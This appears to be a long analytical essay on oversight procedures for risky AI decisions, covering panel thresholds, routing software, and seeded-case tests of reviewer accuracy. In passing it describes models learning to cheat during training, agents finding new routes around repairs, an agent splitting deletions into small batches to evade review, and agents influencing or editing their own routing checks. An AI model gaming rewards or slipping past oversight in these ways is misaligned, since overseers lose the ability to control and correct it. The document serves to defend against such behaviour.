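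The cause also determines what has to change before a restart. In February, when Anthropic noticed that a model was learning to cheat, it discarded three days of training and resumed from a point before the model had learned to do so. Fixing the environment alone would not have removed the behaviour.

No one who approved the activity the first time should help decide whether to restart it. Suppose two members of a five-person panel approved it before and will approve it again whatever they hear. If the panel requires four approvals and the other three members are each right 80% of the time, it approves 10.4% of unsafe proposals. With five new members who are each right 80% of the time, it would approve 0.67%. The original reviewers should still give evidence, since they may know the system best and can explain what persuaded them.

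Finding fresh reviewers is hard in a small company. The company can borrow someone from another team or pay an outside expert, as long as that person's job doesn't depend on the restart. If everyone who understands the system was involved, the company can appoint a critic instead, but this is a weaker substitute.

The proposer must then show that the cause of the failure is gone. Before the first review, the odds that a proposal is safe might be 9 to 1, and three approvals and two refusals from the standard panel would raise them to 36 to 1. After a failure, reviewers may reasonably think a supposedly repaired version is as likely to be unsafe as safe. The same vote then gives odds of only 4 to 1, while four approvals and one refusal give 64 to 1. If a wrong approval is 20 times as bad as a wrong refusal, approval requires odds above 20 to 1, so a simple majority is enough the first time,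 but the restart should need four approvals.

The proposer's evidence should include a test that the old version fails and the new one passes, and tests for similar faults that the repair was not designed to fix. OpenAI's July repairs blocked the known routes, but the agents soon found another. Unresolved warnings should count against approval. During an overhaul that began in April, Anthropic required every repaired training environment to pass a new certification before reuse. It later found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training. Anyone who dismisses a warning should therefore have to record what they checked.

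Finally, the organisation should look for other approvals that share the fault, such as those involving the same server, test report or mistaken assumption, even if the projects have little else in common. In August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had also found models exceeding the intended limits of their tests.

The search can itself be flawed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that the company first scanned about 141,000 records but missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission while collecting records for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. Software selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found no further incidents as serious as the first four. The October cases were milder,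 so a search for equally serious failures could easily have missed them.

When the failures could be serious, the organisation should check every approval that relied on the same faulty test, beginning with those that could cause harm it could not undo. If there were 40 such approvals and four were unsafe, a check of ten chosen at random would miss all four 30% of the time.

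## Letting software choose the procedure

An organisation that reviews irreversible, unprecedented and previously failed decisions differently from routine ones has to recognise each kind when it arrives. People can do this for a few model releases a year, but not for thousands of requests a day from agents, so software has to do some of the routing.

Routing combines three tasks, and software that is good at one may be bad at another. Classifying a decision means establishing facts about it, such as whether anyone could undo a deletion. Choosing a procedure means deciding how much review that kind of decision should get. Choosing a combining rule means deciding how to turn votes into a verdict, for instance by simple majority or with log-odds weights. An organisation can check classifications against what happens later and test combining rules on old votes. But the right amount of review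 depends on how much harm the organisation is willing to risk. Data can't determine that, so people have to set the policy even if software applies it.

### Fixed rules

In 1973 the management scholars Victor Vroom and Philip Yetton published a decision tree for choosing how far a manager should involve subordinates. The manager can decide alone, collect information and then decide alone, consult people one at a time, consult them as a group, or let the group decide by consensus. The manager answers up to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the quality of the decision matters and whether subordinates have to accept it, and the answers rule out some of these five procedures.

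Suppose a manager has to decide whether a coding agent may change production code. Quality matters, the manager lacks information, and it isn't obvious what information to collect. With these answers, the manager can only consult the group or let it decide. If some members will earn a bonus when the agent launches, they don't fully share the company's goals, so the manager can't let the group decide. The manager should therefore hear everyone together and then decide, much as OpenAI's chief executive does with the Safety Advisory Group. But the tree has no question about the manager's own interests or about whether anyone could undo the decision.

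Vroom and Arthur Jago published a revised model in 1988 that replaced most of the yes-or-no answers with five-point scales and combined the ratings in equations. The model was so complicated that they supplied a computer program with it, so software has recommended decision procedures for decades.

The evidence for the original model is encouraging but weak. In a 1978 study by Vroom and Jago, 96 managers described 181 past decisions. About 68% of the decisions that followed the model were successful, compared with 22% of those that didn't. *The Impact of Leaders' Implicit Theories of Employee Participation* (1999) points out that much of the evidence relies on managers' own reports of how they made decisions and how the decisions turned out. A manager who believes in consultation might remember a success as more consultative than it was. Laboratory tests avoid this problem. In an experiment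 with forty groups of five people, on a task likely to provoke disagreement, meeting as a group worked better than consulting members one by one, as the model predicts. However, the experiment measured whether people accepted the decision, and an oversight body needs to know whether it was right. *A Test of the Vroom‐Yetton Decision Model in Seven Field Settings* (Pate and Heiman, 1987) emphasises that the model prescribes what leaders should do, so its advice will be wrong if its assumptions about the results are wrong.

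In research ethics, institutions use a simpler set of fixed rules every day. American regulations sort research on people into three groups. Some low-risk studies, such as many anonymous surveys of adults, are exempt from most requirements. One experienced member of the ethics board can approve a study through expedited review if its type of research is on a published list and it involves no more than minimal risk, meaning roughly the risks of daily life or a routine medical examination. Other studies need approval from a majority of the members present at a meeting of the full board.

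An expedited reviewer can approve a study or require changes, but only the full board can refuse it. This protects researchers from one person's wrong refusal, but participants have no such protection from a wrong approval. For an AI system that could do permanent harm, it makes more sense to let one reviewer refuse a proposal but require more than one to approve it.

US federal guidance recommends that researchers not decide whether their own studies are exempt from review, because they have an interest in the answer. In 2015 the government proposed an online tool that would have let them decide by answering a series of questions, but left it out of the final rule in 2017. Even if the tool had applied the rules perfectly, its results would have depended on answers from people with an interest in avoiding review. A developer that uses a form to choose the review procedure for each proposal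 has the same problem if the proposal's sponsors fill in the form.

### Choosing a rule by its consistency

Software can also use data to choose how to combine votes. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, propose a method called Aggregation by Consistency, which has four steps:

1. List the acceptable rules, such as taking the average score, the median or the lowest score.
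2. Split the reviewers into two groups at random.
3. Apply each rule to both groups separately and measure how much the two results differ.
4. Repeat with new random splits, and keep the rule with the smallest average difference.

For rankings, the difference is the number of pairs of options that the two groups put in opposite order, plus half a point for each pair that either group ties. Suppose a third of the reviewers rank three options A, B, C, a third rank them A, C, B, and a third rank them B, C, A. One rule ranks the options by most first places, and another by fewest last places. Nobody puts C first, so nearly every random group ranks C below both A and B under the first-place rule. Last places are spread evenly, so the order under the last-place rule depends on chance. With at least six reviewers, Berker and colleagues calculate that the average difference is at most 1.31 for the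 first-place rule and at least 1.5 for the last-place rule. The method therefore uses first places, which contain more information in this case.

They also applied the method to 119 proposals for telescope time, each with six to eight scores. With average scores, the two halves disagreed on 36.4% of pairs, whereas random orders would disagree on half. The figure was 37.1% for the median, 40.9% for the highest score and 44.4% for the lowest.

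The lowest score is the least consistent of these because it depends on a single reviewer. But judging a proposal by its lowest score gives every reviewer something close to a veto, which an organisation may well want for irreversible decisions. The method does not account for how harmful each kind of error is.

This can go badly wrong with approval bars. Suppose ten reviewers form two panels of five. Each reviewer is as accurate as those on the standard panel and independent of the others, and 10 of every 100 proposals are unsafe. The table shows how often the two panels reach different verdicts.

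| Approvals needed | Proposals on which the panels differ | Unsafe proposals each panel approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 67.2% |
| 2 | 5.1% | 26.3% |
| 3 | 10.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 35.0% | 0.67% |
| 5 | 39.7% | 0.03% |

Requiring only one approval gives the most consistent decisions, although it lets through two thirds of unsafe proposals. This is because most proposals are safe, and both panels nearly always have at least one member who approves a safe one. Approving everything would be perfectly consistent. Berker and colleagues exclude rules that always give the same answer by requiring every rule to treat all items alike. This requirement excludes fixed rankings, which favour some items over others, but it doesn't exclude approving every proposal, which treats them all alike.

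Consistency is a better guide when reviewers' mistakes are independent noise. Berker and colleagues simulated 100 reviewers ranking 100 items whose true order was known, using two standard models of random error. Under each model, the rule most consistent between random halves of the reviewers also came closest to the true order. But if all the reviewers believe the same misleading test report, both halves will make the same mistake and their results will still agree. An organisation should therefore set the approval bar according to the harm from each error, and use consistency only for smaller choices such as whether to average scores or take the median.

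Committing to the method in advance has a political advantage because an executive then can't switch rules after seeing which one gives the preferred verdict. But reviewers who know how the method works may change their votes to influence which rule it picks. Berker and colleagues acknowledge that they treat votes as fixed.

### Adding reviewers when a model is uncertain

Other systems decide case by case whether a question needs more than one AI model. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, one model answers first, and software estimates its uncertainty from the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer. If the model is too uncertain, a second model criticises the answer and the first revises it. If the first model is still too uncertain, the software adds a supporting model and then possibly an expert, stopping as soon as the uncertainty is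 low enough.

The table compares this method with three others on 500 mathematics problems. It includes the average number of tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) each method used per problem.

| Method | Gemini 2.0 Flash, accuracy | Cost | GPT-4.1 mini, accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 80.0% | 700 | 73.0% | 1,000 |
| Majority of seven answers | 86.4% | 5,200 | 73.8% | 7,300 |
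| Debate on every problem | 74.8% | 11,800 | 73.8% | 16,100 |
| More models only when uncertain | 87.2% | 1,100 | 74.2% | 1,800 |

The saving is large, but accuracy is less than a percentage point higher than with a majority vote for both models. For oversight, the error rate among confident answers matters most. When the model gave every word of its final answer a probability of at least 99%, it was right 85.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% when the lowest probability was under 50%. Uncertainty is therefore a useful signal, but about one in seven of the most confident answers was wrong, and those answers would get no further review.

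In *ARMOR-MAD* (Niu and Zhang, 2026), three models from different developers answer separately and debate only if they disagree. On four tests of 200 questions each, this was more accurate than making the same models debate every question. The gains ranged from 2 percentage points (four questions) on hard mathematics problems to 7.5 points on easier ones. Token use fell only modestly where the models often disagreed. On the hard problems, 83% of questions went to debate, and average token use fell from 25,725 to 23,070. When Niu and Zhang used the models' stated confidence to decide which hard problems to debate, accuracy dropped from 65.5% to 51.5%.

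When the models agreed, their answer was right between 91.2% and 99.4% of the time, depending on the test. On MMLU, a set of general exam questions, the system made 20 mistakes. In 7 of these, the models had agreed at the start, so no debate took place. A panel whose members share errors makes this kind of unanimous mistake.

The system also shows how a small detail can change which cases get more scrutiny. Niu and Zhang say the system skips debate when two of the three models agree, and they set the threshold at 0.67. But two thirds is slightly less than 0.67, so software that applied the formula literally would skip debate only when all three agreed. The results suggest that this happened, because a quarter of the MMLU questions went to debate, and three good models would rarely give three different answers to a question with four options. Here the discrepancy led to more debate than described,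 but a similar one in an oversight system could just as easily lead to less.

A complicated control system may also be no better than a simple one. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied debates among eight copies of one model, in which each copy reads two others' answers before revising its own, and compared several ways of choosing whose answers each copy reads. Over 14 rounds, average accuracy across five tests was 76.9% with random choice, 76.5% with a method guided by uncertainty and 76.3% with a learned method, each using about 57,000 tokens per question. Random choice with a fixed stop after three rounds reached 77.3% with only 12,400 tokens. The differences in accuracy are too small to show that any method is best.

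This experiment didn't test which cases should get a debate, so it doesn't show that an organisation could route proposals at random. But its result is a good reason to compare any learned routing system with a simple alternative, such as a short list of words and commands that always send a proposal to a panel.

Software can even design the procedure. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had one model study records of its team's earlier discussions and propose changes to who speaks when, in what role and with what information. They kept the changes that worked on training problems. In one resulting procedure, an auditor compares the team's provisional consensus with the members' first answers and brings back well-supported points that the team overlooked.

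A team that learned from only 15 mathematics problems averaged 66.7% on five new tests. Its best member scored 48.8% alone, or 58.7% with about as much computing power as the whole team used. Picking a correct answer whenever any member had one would have scored only 59.0%, so the discussions produced some correct answers that no member had found alone.

The gains were largest on tests where the team could tell correct from incorrect reasoning. Another team, working on questions of knowledge and logic, produced at least one correct answer to 87.9% of questions but chose a correct one only 72.8% of the time. Reviewers can seldom check whether a safeguard will hold for a year as easily as they can check a proof, so a procedure learned this way may help them less. Learning a procedure also requires problems with known answers, which an organisation won't have for decisions without precedent.

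### Ten thousand decisions

Suppose a company's agents and staff propose 10,000 decisions in a month, 100 of them irreversible. Software correctly flags 95 of these and wrongly flags 198 (2%) of the other 9,900. The full panel then reviews 293 decisions, about a third of them irreversible, and the five irreversible decisions the software missed get routine review. With five reviewers for each panel case and one for each of the rest, the company needs 11,172 reviews, compared with 50,000 if the panel reviewed everything.

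The five misrouted decisions can cause more wrong approvals than the 95 that reach the panel. Suppose one irreversible proposal in ten is unsafe, and the panel has five independent reviewers and requires four approvals. On average, the panel receives 9.5 unsafe irreversible proposals and approves 0.67% of them, or 0.06. The single reviewers receive the other 0.5 and approve 20% of them, or 0.10. Even a perfect panel would prevent only the 0.06, so the company should work on recognising irreversible decisions before it adds reviewers or requires more approvals.

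One way to do this is to make the software more sensitive. If a stricter setting recognised 99 irreversible decisions but wrongly flagged 6% of the rest, the panel would hear 693 cases. That is 400 more hearings to catch four more irreversible decisions, which is worthwhile if misrouting one does more harm, on average, than holding 100 extra hearings.

The company also can't easily find out how many irreversible decisions the software has labelled routine. If auditors read 500 of the 9,707 decisions with that label, they would miss all five irreversible ones 77% of the time.

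### How routing goes wrong

The five missed decisions are unlikely to be typical. Software that has learned from past cases is most likely to miss a decision that resembles them but differs in an important way. For example, deleting an unused encryption key looks like routine cleanup, but if old backups depend on that key, they become permanently unreadable. A confidence score from the software may not help, because the resemblance that causes the error can also produce a high score. It is safer to treat a decision as routine only if it matches a category that people have approved, and to send all others to a person.

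People and agents can also change a proposal until it fits the routine category. If deleting more than 100 records requires a panel, an agent can delete 1,000 in batches of 50. It may do this without intending to deceive anyone, simply by looking for another way to finish a blocked task and discovering that small batches go through. American banks face the same problem because they must report cash transactions above $10,000. They have to add up a customer's transactions over the day so that splitting a deposit doesn't avoid the report. Routing software should likewise count the total effect of related requests, including those from different agents working on the same task.

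A series of small updates can have the same effect without anyone dividing a proposal. Suppose a model needs a full review only if it scores at least 10% higher than its predecessor. After six updates of 9% each, it scores 68% higher than at the start, but none of the updates got a full review. The software should compare each version with the last one that did. Wording is easier to deal with because software can often inspect the command or code instead of relying on a description such as "minor configuration change".

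An agent can also influence its own review. Routing software, like Claude Code's automatic reviewer, should therefore not receive the agent's explanations. The agent must not be able to edit the routing rules, the records the software learns from, or the labels that mark a server as a test machine. Using the same model as both agent and router adds risk, because the router may miss the same danger the agent missed.

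Retraining can also make routing software less accurate. Suppose the company retrains it every month on past cases and treats every case that caused no trouble as correctly labelled. An irreversible decision that went to routine review and happened to turn out well then becomes an example of a routine decision, and the software will be more likely to miss the next irreversible one. Before retraining, people should classify a sample of the cases without seeing the software's labels.

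Software can use disagreement between reviewers to decide when to call a panel without knowing the right answer, but this misses unsafe requests that all the reviewers approve. Suppose two AI reviewers, each as accurate as those on the standard panel, examine each request, and the software calls a panel if they disagree. Both would approve 4% of unsafe requests if their errors were independent, but 10.4% if their errors had a correlation of 0.4, about what Kohli found. The correlation would also reduce the share of requests sent to a panel from 32% to 19%, which the company might mistake for an improvement in its reviewers. The size of a disagreement may not identify fragile verdicts either, since it was almost unrelated to changes in outcomes in Epstein's wargames.

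### Who approves the chooser

If software chooses the procedure, someone still needs a rule for choosing the software. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock noted in 1962 that needing a rule to choose a rule leads to a regress, because the group then needs another rule to choose that one, and so on.

Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, study which voting rules a group would keep if it could vote to change them. In their model, a change passes if it gets at least s votes. People who expect to favour most proposals want a low s, while those who expect to oppose most proposals want a high one. A rule is self-stable if, for every alternative rule, fewer than s people prefer the alternative, so a vote held under the current rule would never replace it.

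This is less demanding than requiring a rule to select itself from among all possible rules. The economist Semih Koray showed in 2000 that if people's preferences can vary widely enough, only a dictatorship always meets that stricter requirement.

A group can also have one threshold for ordinary decisions and another for changing that threshold. Barberà and Jackson give an example from California, where local school bonds needed approval from two thirds of voters, but a simple majority of the state's voters could change that requirement. In 2000, the state's voters lowered the threshold to 55% with 53.4% of the vote, which would not have been enough to pass a school bond under either the old rule or the new one.

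The same can happen on a review panel. Suppose irreversible decisions need four approvals out of five, but three members would prefer a threshold of three. If three votes are enough to change the threshold, those members can lower it and then approve a release that the other two oppose. Requiring four votes to change the threshold prevents them from doing this.

Routing software makes it easier to overlook a change that reduces scrutiny. The panel can still require four approvals while somebody edits the list of decisions that count as irreversible, or raises the score at which the software calls the panel. Any change that could reduce scrutiny should therefore need at least as many approvals as the strictest procedure it affects. This includes replacing the model behind the router, even if the written rules stay the same. One person can approve a change that only adds scrutiny, with a review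 afterwards to remove it if it is useless.

Barberà and Jackson prove that there is always a stable pair of rules, one for ordinary decisions and one for changing the rules. For some groups, no single rule is stable if it has to do both jobs. They effectively end the regress by using the same threshold at every higher level, so the rule for changing rules also governs changes to itself. An oversight body can do the same. But a stable rule isn't necessarily a good one, and Barberà and Jackson don't try to rank rules by quality. If everyone at a company wants fast releases, a rule that requires only one approval could be very stable. The people who approve the routing rules should therefore include some who don't gain from releases.

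### Escalating and relaxing

Software that may only escalate can add to the review a written rule requires but can't reduce it, so it can waste reviewers' time. If it may relax review as well, it can also send a dangerous proposal to a single reviewer when the rule would have required more.

Suppose the company in the example of 10,000 decisions also has a written list of irreversible actions. The list alone identifies 80 of the 100 irreversible decisions and wrongly includes 1% of the reversible ones. The table assumes that the software's mistakes are independent of the list's.

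| What the software may do | Cases the panel hears | Irreversible decisions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because only the list decides | 179 | 20 |
| Only add cases to those on the list | 394 | 1 |
| Add cases and remove them from the list | 293 | 5 |

Letting the software remove cases saves 101 hearings but misses four more irreversible decisions, or one for about every 25 hearings saved. The real difference in missed decisions is probably smaller, because a decision that isn't on the list is likely to be hard for the software to recognise too. Still, the company should start with software that can only escalate, because even if it works poorly, it can't remove a review that the list requires.

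If the software escalates hundreds of false alarms, the panel can become as inattentive as developers who approve permission requests all day. An agent could also hide one dangerous request among many that trigger the panel. The company should therefore track how many cases each panel member judges in a day, and slow the agents down when there are too many.

Letting software relax review is easiest to justify for actions that are frequent and easy to undo, because the company can learn from the software's mistakes. The company can first have the software only make recommendations while the panel still hears every case. It should also limit the permission to named categories and set an expiry date. For irreversible decisions, the panel would have to hear so many cases to rule out a small but unacceptable error rate that it would already have done most of the work the software was meant to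 save.

Software should never send a panel a request to halt a dangerous agent, because the agent would keep running while the panel meets. It should send the panel only the decision to restart the agent.

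## Testing whether a review procedure works

In most of the examples so far, each reviewer is right 80% of the time. A real organisation has to measure its reviewers' accuracy, which is harder than measuring how often they agree.

A review procedure's reliability is how consistently it gives the same verdict on the same case, and its validity is how often that verdict is right. Two panels that approve every proposal with a long safety report and refuse all others would reach the same verdicts, but those verdicts could often be wrong because a long report doesn't show that a proposal is safe.

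| Proposal | First panel | Second panel | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, long report | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| B, long report | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| C, short report | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| D, long report | Approve | Approve | Refuse |

The panels agree on all four proposals but are right about only one. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives a similar example, in which two committees choose scientific papers by counting their references.

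An unreliable procedure can't be very accurate. When two panels disagree about a question of fact, at least one of them is wrong, so panels that disagree on 20% of cases have an average error rate of at least 10%.

AI reviewers can be very reliable but have poor validity. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models that choose the better of two answers. Repeated runs of one small model, Qwen 3 8B, had a reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect. Yet it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, although each answer appeared equally often in both positions. Reviewers can also agree because they are all lenient. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI ratings of research hypotheses with scientists' ratings. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while the AI models rated almost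 everything as acceptable, and no model's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35.

### Sending the same cases to two panels

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice tested the reliability of its peer review. In 2014 its chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two separate committees review each one. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version from 2021, in which the committees didn't know that any paper had a duplicate.

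| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if both had accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Papers one committee accepted and the other did not | about 49% | about 51% |

A paper that one committee accepted therefore had only an even chance of being accepted by the other. The 2014 figure is imprecise because each committee accepted fewer than 50 of the papers, and Cortes and Lawrence estimate that the true value could be between about 38% and 62%. The 2021 disagreement rate is also a little too low because it counts as agreements 118 papers that were withdrawn after their authors saw the reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%, almost the same as in 2014.

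The comparison with chance is important because two panels that approve most proposals will agree most of the time whatever they base their verdicts on. If each approved 95% of proposals at random, they would agree on 90.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance-corrected agreement is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For NeurIPS, it was about 0.31 in 2014 and 0.34 in 2021.

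Many of the disagreements concerned borderline papers, so a verdict close to the approval bar is partly luck. In 2021 the person recommending a verdict could mark it as one that might go the other way, and counting these cases as agreement lowers the disagreement rate from 23.0% to 16.0%. Beygelzimer and colleagues later asked committee members about papers on which the committees had disagreed. In 48% of the responses, members called the paper borderline, in 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they said the other committee had been right.

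Other disagreements were more serious. Sometimes one committee found a significant problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but they reached opposite verdicts. An organisation that runs this test should read the reasons behind every disagreement, because a missed flaw matters much more than a difference in taste.

Discussion barely brought the 2021 committees closer together, raising the correlation between their average scores from 0.575 to 0.586. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, explain how discussion can increase agreement within a panel without improving its choices. At ICLR, another machine-learning conference, the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same paper in 2025 rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after authors replied and reviewers conferred. When Arbuzov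 and colleagues simulated similar score changes without giving the reviewers new information, the reviewers agreed more, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real discussions may add information, so the simulation doesn't show that ICLR's discussions did harm.

NeurIPS accepted a paper if either of two committees recommended it and nobody found a fatal flaw, which let in 92 papers that would otherwise have been rejected. An AI developer should instead hold back any proposal on which its two panels disagree.

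With AI reviewers, an organisation can repeat the review, as Epstein did with the wargame rulings. How consistent the verdicts are depends heavily on how close the cases are. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare closely matched answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts differed from its own most common verdict, and it took 11 runs for a majority vote to match the 50-run result 95% of the time. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, reviewed 774 records eight times each to judge whether agents had been honest about work they left unfinished. It gave the same verdict all eight times on 91.1% of the records.

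### A noise audit

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use "noise" to mean unwanted variation in professional judgements, as opposed to bias, where errors tend in one direction. A noise audit measures noise by having many professionals judge the same case separately, which can be done without knowing the right answer.

strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), a review of their book *Noise*, reports an audit that two of them ran at an insurance company. The median difference between two underwriters' prices for the same policy was 55% of their average, as when one asks for $7,250 and the other for $12,750. For claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, the median difference was 43%. When the three asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much they expected expert judgements to vary, the median answer was 10%.

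An AI developer could give ten of its reviewers the same file and ask each to estimate the chance that a safeguard will fail within a year. If the answers range from 1% to 30%, the verdict may depend mostly on who is on the panel.

### Cases with known answers

To measure validity, an organisation can mix seeded cases, whose right answers it already knows, into the real cases under review. One might be a code change with a planted flaw, and another a change that engineers have run safely for years.

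Testing whether a review procedure reaches the right verdict requires a correct answer from a source other than that procedure. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers resubmitted papers to journals that had already published them. Only three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. Nine papers then went through review, and the journals rejected eight of them, mostly for "serious methodological flaws". The experiment shows that the journals were unreliable, but not which verdict was right, since the original acceptance may have been the mistake.

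Suppose an organisation seeds 300 unsafe proposals and a panel catches them all. As with the 300 trouble-free experiments in the earlier example, the organisation can be 95% confident only that the panel's miss rate is below about 1%, because a panel that misses 1% of unsafe proposals would still get a perfect score 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

In general, the upper limit p after n cases without a miss is the solution of

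(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which is close to 3/n when n is larger than about 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. Showing that a miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 seeded cases without a miss. If the panel misses one, it takes about 4,740.

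Few human panels could review enough seeded cases for this test. If a panel hears 1,000 cases a month and 2% of them are seeded unsafe proposals, it needs 15 months to reach 300 seeded cases and more than 12 years to reach 3,000. An AI reviewer can get through 3,000 much faster, but the cases have to be substantially different from one another. If they are variations on ten flaws, a reviewer that can't recognise one of those flaws will probably miss it every time, so the test is closer to ten cases than to 3,000. Any limit the test places on the miss rate also applies only to dangers that resemble the seeded ones.

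The organisation needs seeded safe cases too, because a panel that refuses everything would catch every unsafe one. Pairs of nearly identical cases are especially informative. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), researchers tested AI judges on texts altered either in substance or only in style. Judges that were good at ignoring changes of style averaged 0.945 out of 1 for ignoring them, but only 0.319 for responding to changes of substance. A developer could submit one plan with working backups and an otherwise identical plan without them. If the missing backups make the second plan unsafe, a reviewer who approves both has missed the danger.

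Someone outside the panel should keep the answers and make sure that a seeded unsafe proposal can't go ahead if the panel approves it.

### What happens after the verdict

Following up real decisions can reveal dangers that nobody thought to plant in a test. But a refused proposal usually leaves no outcome to learn from. In *Noise*, an article that preceded the book, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) point out that loan officers often wait years to see how their loans turn out and almost never learn what happens to the applicants they reject.

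Suppose the standard panel decides 1,000 proposals by majority vote, 100 of them unsafe. It approves about 854, including 6 unsafe ones, and refuses 146, including 52 safe ones. If the organisation eventually discovers every unsafe approval, it learns that 0.7% of its approvals were wrong. But because it doesn't know how many of the refused proposals were unsafe, it can't calculate that the panel approves 5.8% of unsafe proposals or that more than a third of the refusals were mistakes.

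Peer review is unusual because authors can publish a rejected paper elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014. One of them had gathered more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. Reviewers' scores correlated weakly with later citations among the rejected papers (0.22) and not significantly among the accepted ones (0.05). Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than good ones. This is plausible, but the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a narrow range makes any correlation harder to detect.

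Few refused AI proposals are ever reconsidered, so an organisation that wants to check its refusals has to retest some of them. It can run a random sample of the refused proposals in a copy of its systems, or give them to a new panel that doesn't know the first verdict. If an action is easy to undo, it can also let a few refused requests through under close supervision. It can't let through a request to publish dangerous model weights, so for such decisions it has to rely mainly on seeded cases, which are test proposals whose correct verdict is known in advance.

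Approvals need a follow-up date, because a coding agent that has caused no outage after a week may still have introduced an unnoticed flaw.

### Which figures to keep

An organisation should keep the following figures for each procedure, separately for each kind of decision.

| Figure | Where it comes from | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unsafe cases approved | Seeded unsafe cases, checked against later failures | Planted flaws may be easier to spot than real ones |
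| Share of safe cases refused | Seeded safe cases and tests of refused proposals | Safe cases may be too obviously safe |
| Agreement on repeats, with kappa | A second panel or a second run | Shared errors increase it |
| Effective number of votes | Correlation of reviewers' errors on seeded cases | A few errors give only a rough estimate |
| Time per case | Records of the actual work | A short time may mean skill or inattention |
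| Share of cases escalated | The routing log | It can fall because reviewers miss the same dangers |

When the reviewers are AI models, Yang and colleagues also track whether the software could read the model's answer and what the software did if it couldn't. If the software treats an unreadable answer as an approval, the organisation may be counting approvals that no reviewer gave.

### Reviewers who know about the test

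Suppose a reviewer normally catches 80% of unsafe proposals but catches 95% when they suspect a test. If they recognise half of the seeded cases as tests, the organisation will measure a catch rate of 87.5% and think the reviewer misses 12.5% of unsafe proposals instead of 20%. A suspicious reviewer may also refuse more safe proposals, which would make the procedure look more cautious than it is.

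Kahneman and colleagues tried to prevent this in noise audits at two financial companies. They had all the participants judge the cases on the same day and did not tell them that the study was about reliability.

A test can also be affected if the people behind a proposal know that two panels are reviewing it. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the authors knew their papers had been duplicated, but the committees did not. For 50 papers, the authors replied only to reviews of the copy with the higher score. On average, the committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers, compared with 25.8% of the others, and Beygelzimer and colleagues suspect that the authors' behaviour explains the difference. A team that wants approval could similarly focus on the panel that seems more favourable.

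An organisation can avoid deceiving its reviewers by telling them that some cases are tests, without saying which. This may make them more careful with every case, which is welcome as long as the tests continue. Afterwards, the organisation can ask them to guess which cases were tests. If they do better than chance, the test cases need to look more ordinary. AI reviewers may notice tests too, for example from invented company names, so their test cases should be copies of real cases with as few changes as possible.

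### When to replace a procedure

The best evidence for replacing a procedure comes from a trial in which the old and new procedures judge the same cases separately while the old one remains binding. Suppose each judges 300 seeded unsafe proposals. The old procedure misses 24 and the new one misses 12, including 6 that both miss. The comparison depends on the 24 proposals that only one procedure catches. The new procedure catches 18 of these and the old one catches 6. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

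The organisation must compare this gain with any increase in wrong refusals. Suppose the old procedure also refuses 30 of 300 seeded safe proposals and the new one refuses 39. If 10 of every 100 real proposals are unsafe, the change would prevent 0.4 wrong approvals per 100 proposals and cause 2.7 more wrong refusals. Before counting any extra time, the change is worthwhile only if a wrong approval is more than about seven times as bad as a wrong refusal. The nine additional refusals could easily be due to chance, so the organisation should test more safe cases if it considers a wrong approval roughly seven times as bad.

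Perfect scores can make such comparisons misleading. If one procedure has no misses in 300 cases and another has none in 3,000, the rule of three gives upper limits of 1% and 0.1% on their miss rates, but the difference may only reflect the longer test. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that comparing options by this rule can produce incoherent assessments.

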